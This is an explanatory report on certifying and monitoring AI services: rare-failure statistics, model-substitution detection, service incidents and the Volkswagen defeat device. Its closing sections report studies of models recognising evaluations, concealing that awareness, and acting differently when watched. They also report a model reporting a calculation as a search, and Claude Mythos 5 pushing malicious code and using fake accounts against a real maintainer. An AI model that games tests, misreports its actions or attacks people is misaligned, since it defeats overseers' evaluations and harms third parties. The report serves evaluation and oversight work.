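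Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine initial beliefs with new evidence. If an observer starts with no particular belief about a program's reliability, and the program runs for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of running for a billion more.

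For chatbots, one failure in a million conversations is a far less demanding target than one in a billion hours, and AI systems are also easier to test in some ways. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If their system received one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. An AI company can also test quickly, by running thousands of conversations at once. A large company could probably run three million easily, provided it can generate realistic conversations and judge the replies.

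In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and they deny having set a fixed number. Their argument therefore allows testing for one-in-a-million failures, but anyone who reports such a low rate should be able to point to millions of relevant trials or to very good evidence of another kind.

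Littlewood and Strigini describe aviation guidance that set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good development practice instead. They object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying the software by a method that can't establish it. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, by contrast, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection must also have separate safety mechanisms. This approach seems more honest, although the extra mechanisms help only if they don't fail at the same time as the software.

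### How far a self-driving car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formulas to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

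That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing it. For the AI service that fails once in a million conversations, three million conversations would probably reveal a failure, but measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 million.

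Common events take much less driving to test. It takes 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that the cars match the human rate for reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not establish whether the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries, and they recommended pilot studies and rules that could change as evidence came in.

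The robotaxi company Waymo has since run something close to that experiment. By March 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver and were covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the total will have passed 275 million during the summer. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 94% reduction. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain.

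This is good evidence, but Waymo could collect most of it only by putting the cars on the road. It also applies only to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, since the cars drive nowhere else (Quartz, 2026). The rarest events remain hard to measure because, at 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need 42 years to drive Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles.

After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had found statistically significant reductions in crashes with injuries and in crashes that set off an airbag. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are rarer. A typical human driver would average only about 1.2 of them over that distance and would have a 30% chance of having none, so even if Waymo had none in Atlanta, that would be weak evidence that it has fewer of them than human drivers.

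### How much prior evidence can save

However, engineers usually know how a product works, how similar products have performed and how carefully the maker built it. If this knowledge already gives them good reason to believe the product is safe, they should need less testing to confirm it.

Suppose a chatbot either has a fault that causes one failure per million conversations or doesn't have it. An assessor who thinks these equally likely needs about 2.9 million conversations without a failure to become 95% sure that the fault is absent. An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs only about 750,000. In this example, good prior evidence cuts the testing by three quarters, which could well determine whether a company can afford to do it.

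But it has not replaced the testing. If the second assessor reads only 10,000 clean conversations, their confidence rises from 90% to 90.1%, so nearly all of it still comes from what they believed at the start.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. An engineer has seen a program run for only a thousand hours without failure and wants to believe it has an even chance of running for a million. In one version of their calculation, the engineer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, which then raised it by four percentage points.

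A company might base its initial confidence in a product on the past success of its development method. If an observer begins with no opinion about the method, and it has succeeded on all *n* previous products, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence. But those eight products must be known to be free of the fault, and if the fault causes only one failure per million uses, showing this takes a very long record of use for each product. The new product must also be similar enough to the old ones, and they found no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

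Knowledge of the design can be stronger evidence. A simple program that changes little from one version to the next is easier to trust, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it has a certain property. But a proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

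Language models are a difficult case for this approach. They are very large, nobody writes their behaviour line by line, and a new version may behave differently in ways its developers did not intend. The previous version's record is still some evidence about the new one, especially after a small change, but it would be hard to justify starting out 90% sure that a particular rare failure is absent.

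The Note 7 shows how prior evidence can mislead even careful engineers. Before the first recall in the United States, Samsung had identified the flaw in the original batteries and could see that the second supplier's batteries did not have it. Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) reports that a Samsung executive later said the company was "very comfortable" moving all production to that supplier. Samsung was right about the original flaw, but its absence was very weak evidence that the batteries had no others. The second supplier's batteries had uneven welds, which left sharp edges that could pierce the insulation and cause a short circuit.

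Even so, finding the original flaw let Samsung check for it in another supplier's batteries without waiting for tens of thousands of phones to catch fire. Knowledge of a design may be most useful for deciding where to look. If testers know what triggers a failure, they can create those conditions, and a fault that appears once in a million ordinary uses may then appear in every second test. Several methods for estimating rare AI failures build on this idea.

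## Testing a released AI model as an ordinary customer

A certification body can get access to an AI service much as it buys a refrigerator to test. It opens an ordinary account, pays the listed price and starts sending requests. However, it has to test the service differently from a refrigerator.

Refrigerators of the same model differ slightly because the factory builds each one separately, which is why ENERGY STAR's certification bodies buy four. Copies of an AI model all contain the same weights, the numbers that the developer fixed in training, so a tester learns no more from four copies than from one. Results vary because users send different inputs, the same input can produce different replies, and the companies that serve the model run it on different hardware, with different settings and instructions. The tester therefore has to sample inputs instead of copies, on each service that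 customers use.

A tester needs to check both whether the service still runs the certified system and whether the service behaves acceptably. One check can't replace the other, because an updated system may behave just as well as the certified one, and an unchanged system may have a fault that nobody noticed before certification.

### Comparing a purchased service with a reference model

Many companies may sell access to the same AI model, especially if its developer has published the weights (an open-weight model). Customers usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and get text back. Running a large model is expensive, and a company can save money by quantising it (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by answering with a smaller model without telling customers.

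Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. Since replies to the same prompt vary even on an honest service, their test compares two collections of replies:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The tester sends each prompt about ten times to the purchased service and ten times to a reference model on a trusted computer, with the same settings. This gives 250 replies from each.
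3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. The program averages these counts for pairs of reference replies, for pairs of purchased replies, and for mixed pairs with one of each.
5. It adds the two averages for unmixed pairs and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. The result measures the distance between the two services.

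Suppose two reference replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two purchased replies match at 14, and one reply of each kind match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the two services were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To check whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the program pools the replies, then splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ.

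The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. In simulations with 250 replies from each of the two models compared, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-generated). The test always detected a swap to a model from a different family, but it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three quarters of the time.

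"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 services for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so on average it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 31 services. Each audit cost under a dollar. One Perplexity service's outputs differed from those of the Llama model it advertised about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5, another company's model, would have.

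A service that differs from the reference is not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between a service's distance from the reference and the difference in their accuracy. For a certification body, a failed comparison mainly means that its original evidence may no longer apply.

If the weights are secret, the tester can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of three unofficial resellers. One sold access to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, and its replies differed from OpenAI's for both models. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

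### Honest variation and partial substitution

A dishonest company could send only some of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against model equality testing. When a quantised model answered one request in five, the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, it rarely detected quantisation even when the quantised model answered every request.

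Substitutions are harder to detect because honest companies also choose different randomness settings, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own standing instructions, often without documenting any of this. A tester who treats every difference as a substitution will accuse many honest companies, but one who allows for too much variation will miss real substitutions.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish legitimate but unusual settings from the use of a different model. The tester collects 200 replies and uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each one is. An unusual setting tends to shift the whole batch, so the program adjusts for the common shift and then counts the replies that are still very improbable. If another model wrote 20 of the 200, some of those 20 should be among them. To set the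 limit for this count, the tester runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a limit high enough for all of them to pass.

On 26 apparently honest services, this method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When one request in ten went to another model, the method used 200 requests and detected the substitution with a probability between 33% and 100% in the four main comparisons. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the calculations took a few minutes on one graphics processor. An adapted version of model equality testing detected nothing under the same conditions. The new method's developers chose those conditions, which may favour it, but the result fits what Cai and colleagues found.

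*API-TAIL* also reports an odd failure. With ordinary user settings, the method had a 69% chance of detecting an older Qwen model when one company served it, but no chance, even with 400 requests, when the developer's own platform served the same model.

The method also needs the model's weights, as does the earlier method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). An ordinary customer can't get the weights of a closed model. A certification body might be able to, because it could require access to a reference copy as a condition of the certificate.

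### What the replies can't reveal

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much in identifying it. Cai and colleagues told several models to present themselves as Meta's Llama, and most of them usually did. Even without that instruction, the models gave unreliable answers about their own size or quantisation.

Turning off a model's randomness does not guarantee identical text. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Differences in hardware and software can change a reply even when the weights are the same. A tester can set a tolerance by measuring this harmless variation directly. *DiFR* (2025) compared results from the correct configuration, run on different GPUs and with different software, with results from incorrect configurations.

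*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in the randomness setting only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the model was the same and only the amount of reasoning before each answer had changed. A tester may therefore have trouble telling whether an alarm was caused by a cheaper model or by the right model doing less reasoning. Customers may not care about the cause if the answers get worse, but the certification body needs to know what to ask the company to fix.

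Hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, using one reduced tokens per second by less than 3% when the server was busy. However, the company has to install it and let customers check the proof, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

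Even with perfect evidence, somebody must decide how similar two services need to be to count as the same. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the EU AI Act has no test of its own for deciding this when both systems are in use at the same time. Suppose a supplier sells two versions of a face-recognition system for airports, equally accurate but with different speeds and interfaces. Whether evidence about one applies to the other depends largely on standards and rules outside the Act. A certification scheme would have to specify in advance which differences it allows.

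### Moonshot's checks on other companies' services

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models. After customers complained that some companies were running the models badly, Moonshot tested those companies' services itself. It examined tool calls, the requests a model sends to have other software do something, such as search a database. The other software may reject a tool call that doesn't follow an exact format.

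Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each service that runs the model. In November 2025, all the tool calls from Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2 Thinking had the right format, compared with between 83% and 100% at other services. The tests also measured how often a service made a tool call in the same cases as Moonshot's. Because the model is partly random, Moonshot's own service scored only about 76% on this measure in repeated runs. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 73%, and two companies did not meet that standard.

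This is a sensible way to set a tolerance, and it tests something customers rely on. But Moonshot sells access to Kimi too, so it is judging its competitors against its own service. It has also published half of the test requests, which helps companies find their mistakes but would let them tune their services to those requests.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later, more extensive set of checks. The six parts include long mathematics problems that can expose quantisation errors shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives companies early access so that they can correct their services before customers use them, and it plans to publish a table of results. Many of the early problems arose because companies or users had chosen the wrong settings.

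### Repeating a fixed test

A certification body can check whether a service still behaves acceptably by writing a fixed set of prompts, with rules for judging the replies, and running it at regular intervals.

Scores from different dates can be misleading. If a service passes 97% of the tests in March and 95% in September, it may have become worse, but the grading software may also have changed. To rule out a change in grading, the certification body can keep a frozen copy of the system as certified and test it and the current service on the same day with the same grader. The copy needs the original instructions, filters and tools as well as the model. For a closed model, the developer would have to keep the old version available. Otherwise the certification body can regrade the replies it saved, but it can't test the old version on new prompts.

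Suppose the test has 1,000 prompts, of which the reference version fails 20 and the current service fails 35. The comparison depends on the prompts where their results differ. Say there are 35 of these: 25 that only the current service fails and 10 that only the reference fails. If nothing had changed, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this unfavourable to the current service would happen less than 1% of the time. The certification body can therefore be fairly confident that the service is worse on this test.

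Smaller declines take more prompts to detect. If the normal pass rate is 80%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts on each of the two versions being compared for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 77%, treating the two sets of results as independent.

### How long a fault waits for the next test

If a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, the next test comes on average half an interval after the fault appears. That is six months with annual tests and about 15 days with monthly tests.

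The average delay in detecting a fault is longer if a test can miss it. If the interval between tests is *T* and each test independently has a probability *d* of detecting the fault, the average delay is *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2). For an annual test that detects the fault half the time, that is 18 months.

AI services change often enough for this to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 services every hour over more than four months, though not all for the whole period. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Almost all involved open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, two replied that they couldn't share details, and one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

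At that rate, and if changes happen at random, a service has a 58% chance of changing at least once between two annual tests. Many changes will be harmless, but the certification body can't assume that a particular change is harmless without testing.

The hourly checks relied on log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Each check needs only one token of output, so checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

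*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap method that needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers looked for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. The researchers recorded 50 replies to each of up to five such prompts, then requested three more replies per prompt every day.

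Eight of the 53 services in the study showed a lasting change over 23 days. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year, well above the earlier study's figure, although the two studies used different services and thresholds. A public change log confirmed one case, in which Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one.

These methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. They could still be very useful for surveillance, because a certification body could run a cheap check every hour and repeat the full test whenever it detects a change. This would greatly shorten the delay in detecting changes that affect every request, but a fault on only a few servers could easily go undetected.

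### The 2025 faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began getting worse answers. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces it to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models:

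- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August, meant to spread the load between servers, made it much worse, and at the peak on 31 August it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally produced tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply.
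- Also on 25 August, an update exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

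In *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the faults. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

An outside tester could also easily have missed the routing error. It lasted about 30 days, including about six days after the change that made it worse. The table shows how likely a test run at fixed intervals would have been to fall within each period.

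| Interval between tests | Average wait for the next test | Chance of a test during the 30 days | Chance of a test during the worst six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 8% | 2% |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 33% | 7% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 100% | 20% |
| One week | 3.5 days | 100% | 86% |
| One day | 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

Even a test run while requests were being misrouted might have found nothing. At the initial rate, about eight of 1,000 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those may still have received good replies. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one misrouted message. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Because requests in one session were not independent, a tester would have learned more from many short sessions on different accounts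 than from one long session.

The place of purchase mattered even more. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and fewer than four in a million on Google's. A tester who bought access through Google would have needed to send at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering the error.

### Similar faults in coding assistants

OpenAI investigated similar complaints that autumn from users who said its coding assistant, Codex, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reports several smaller causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. A software fault that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A new feedback command helped because it let engineers trace a reported conversation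 to the exact hardware that had handled it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse again in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt code quality.

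Anthropic had tested the new instruction internally for several weeks without seeing a decline. When it later investigated, it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use had initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. It plans to have more employees use the same version of Claude Code that customers use.

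None of the three changes affected the API, so a tester who bought access there would have found nothing wrong. Even in Claude Code, the memory fault appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. To trigger it, the tester would have had to start a piece of work, leave it for that long and then resume, as customers often do, rather than send a set of prompts one after another.

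## Products that behave differently under test

A tester who opens an ordinary account hides their identity, but their requests may still look like a test. This matters if the product behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to certify a car's exhaust emissions entirely in a laboratory. In the test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable, but the test is also easy to recognise, because a car on rollers can cover several miles without anyone turning the steering wheel.

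According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation to Volkswagen, the cars' software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. Such software is known in US law as a defeat device and is banned.

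The cheating came to light because researchers tested the cars on the road. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both met it in the laboratory. The third car, made by another company, generally stayed within the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators then demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests.

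EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States (Automotive Fleet, *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs*, 2015). Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide (European Court of Auditors, *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal*, 2019).

The affected Volkswagens would have passed the certification test every time it was repeated. A large enough sample of Galaxy Note 7 phones would eventually have included a faulty one, but a certification body could have tested a thousand of these cars in the laboratory and found nothing, even though every one had the fault. Testing two of them on the road was enough to raise concern.

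A gap between a car's laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating, because carmakers can tune a car to do well in the laboratory without software that detects the test. The European Commission's research centre had reported such a gap for NOx in 2011. These gaps can be large. Official carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while the European Court of Auditors cites an estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

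### The vehicle checks that Europe adopted

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) made it compulsory for member states to check vehicles already on the market. Each year, a member state must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. If a state carries out more than five tests, emissions tests must make up at least 20% of the minimum number.

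Market surveillance authorities must consider substantiated complaints and, where appropriate, test cars on the road and in the laboratory. They must also require manufacturers to provide any information needed for the checks, including access to software and algorithms. The European Commission can now test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect*.

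Germany's authority planned to inspect only 70 vehicles a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term, according to the carmakers' association VDA. That may be enough to catch a defeat device in a popular model, since testing one car can reveal it, but only if the software doesn't recognise the test.

The EU also added a road test to the certification of new models. The Court of Auditors found that this had significantly reduced NOx emissions from diesel cars, but warned that manufacturers might optimise for the new test while emissions outside its set conditions stayed high. It suggested testing cars outside those conditions too. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that EPA had similarly told manufacturers in 2015 that it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices. The FCC's question about testing radios without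 the manufacturer's test mode comes from the same concern.

### How often AI models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, expressed or measured, that it is probably being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results can be very different. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied three of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

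- They showed the model a record of an interaction and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features such as exam-style questions seemed to explain most of this.
- They searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. These appeared in 27% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations.
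- They searched the same reasoning for any thoughts about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming. The figures were 62%, 76% and 0.12%.

Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Anyone who read only the models' statements would have concluded that awareness was falling, when it had risen.

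Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this measure in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the highest recent figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is weaker than concluding that it was in one. To judge how well the model tells tests from real use, one would also need to know how often it considers this during ordinary work.

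### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Plenty of evidence shows that models often suspect they are being tested. Showing that they then behave differently is harder, because a model could notice a test and carry on as before. Anthropic's internal measure counts only cases where awareness of a test appears to shape a concrete choice, but cheema points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

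One way to check whether a model behaves differently under test is to tell it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

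Another way is to change the model internally. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes such experiments in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, although changing a model's internals may also affect other things.

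These results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but an OpenAI study found that tests made models look less safe. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, a model might mistake a test of whether it respects a restriction for a test of whether it can finish the job.

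Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model more reckless. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

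They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake outside a test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

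Behaving differently under test can make an AI system look either safer or less safe than it is in use, so a certification body can't assume that every system is somewhat less safe than its test results indicate. It would have to measure the gap for each system.

### Deliberate cheating and learned behaviour

Volkswagen installed its defeat device deliberately, but a language model can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Training rewards the model for scoring well, and reasoning about what the grader is looking for can raise its score.

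Some evidence suggests that training increases evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn reports that during one long training run, the share of tests in which a model expressed awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a sharper rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80%, on tests that closely resembled some of its training material. This is more like a carmaker tuning its engines for the laboratory than installing a defeat device, although a dishonest AI company could also build the equivalent of a defeat device.

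The result may be the same for customers, but the distinction matters for enforcement. An inspector with access to a car's software can look for the instructions that detect a test and then ask who wrote them. A language model has no such instructions, and its developer may not know about the behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with awareness of being tested that models don't express. Such access would be the closest equivalent to the EU's rule on vehicle software, but the methods for interpreting models' internals are much less mature.

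A company misleads its customers if it discovers that its model behaves better in tests than in deployment and keeps advertising the test results, whether or not anyone designed the behaviour.

### Tests built from real requests

If models recognise tests because they look artificial, one solution is to make the tests out of real conversations. OpenAI's method, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, works as follows:

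1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discards the old model's reply.
3. The new model, which is not yet on sale, writes a reply instead.
4. Grading software counts known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones.
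5. After release, OpenAI measures the same things in real use and compares them with the forecast.

GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested was about as low in these tests as in real conversations, by all three measures. It classified 5.1% of the tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

That is a large improvement on traditional tests, but most ordinary conversations contain few signs of a test anyway. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* asks whether the situations that still look like tests to a model are also the ones that matter most for safety. If so, a low average could hide a serious problem.

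OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for GPT-5.4 covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several models, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the comparison was possible and the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, were right in 7. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

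However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate than the simulation in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was no better on the average score that OpenAI had chosen in advance. The simulation did better where the rates had changed substantially, which is when a forecast is most useful.

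The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated set-up and the real service. But when OpenAI applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, it found that the audit would have detected the behaviour before release.

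Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding work. When a judging model had to pick the real record from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model more information, such as the original code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

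OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed in an agent during internal use. It reports that improving the agent's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is some evidence that realistic tests can help developers fix unsafe behaviour as well as predict it.

Realistic simulations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Past requests also can't show what users will do with a feature that doesn't exist yet. The study's 1.3 million conversations included none from business customers or API users and none with an attached file, so the forecasts may not hold for those cases.

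A more basic obstacle for a certification body is that the conversations are private and the developer has them. OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. This is good enough for a rough independent check. For anything more precise, the certification body would have to supervise the developer running the test on private data, or wait until after release and measure failures in production traffic.

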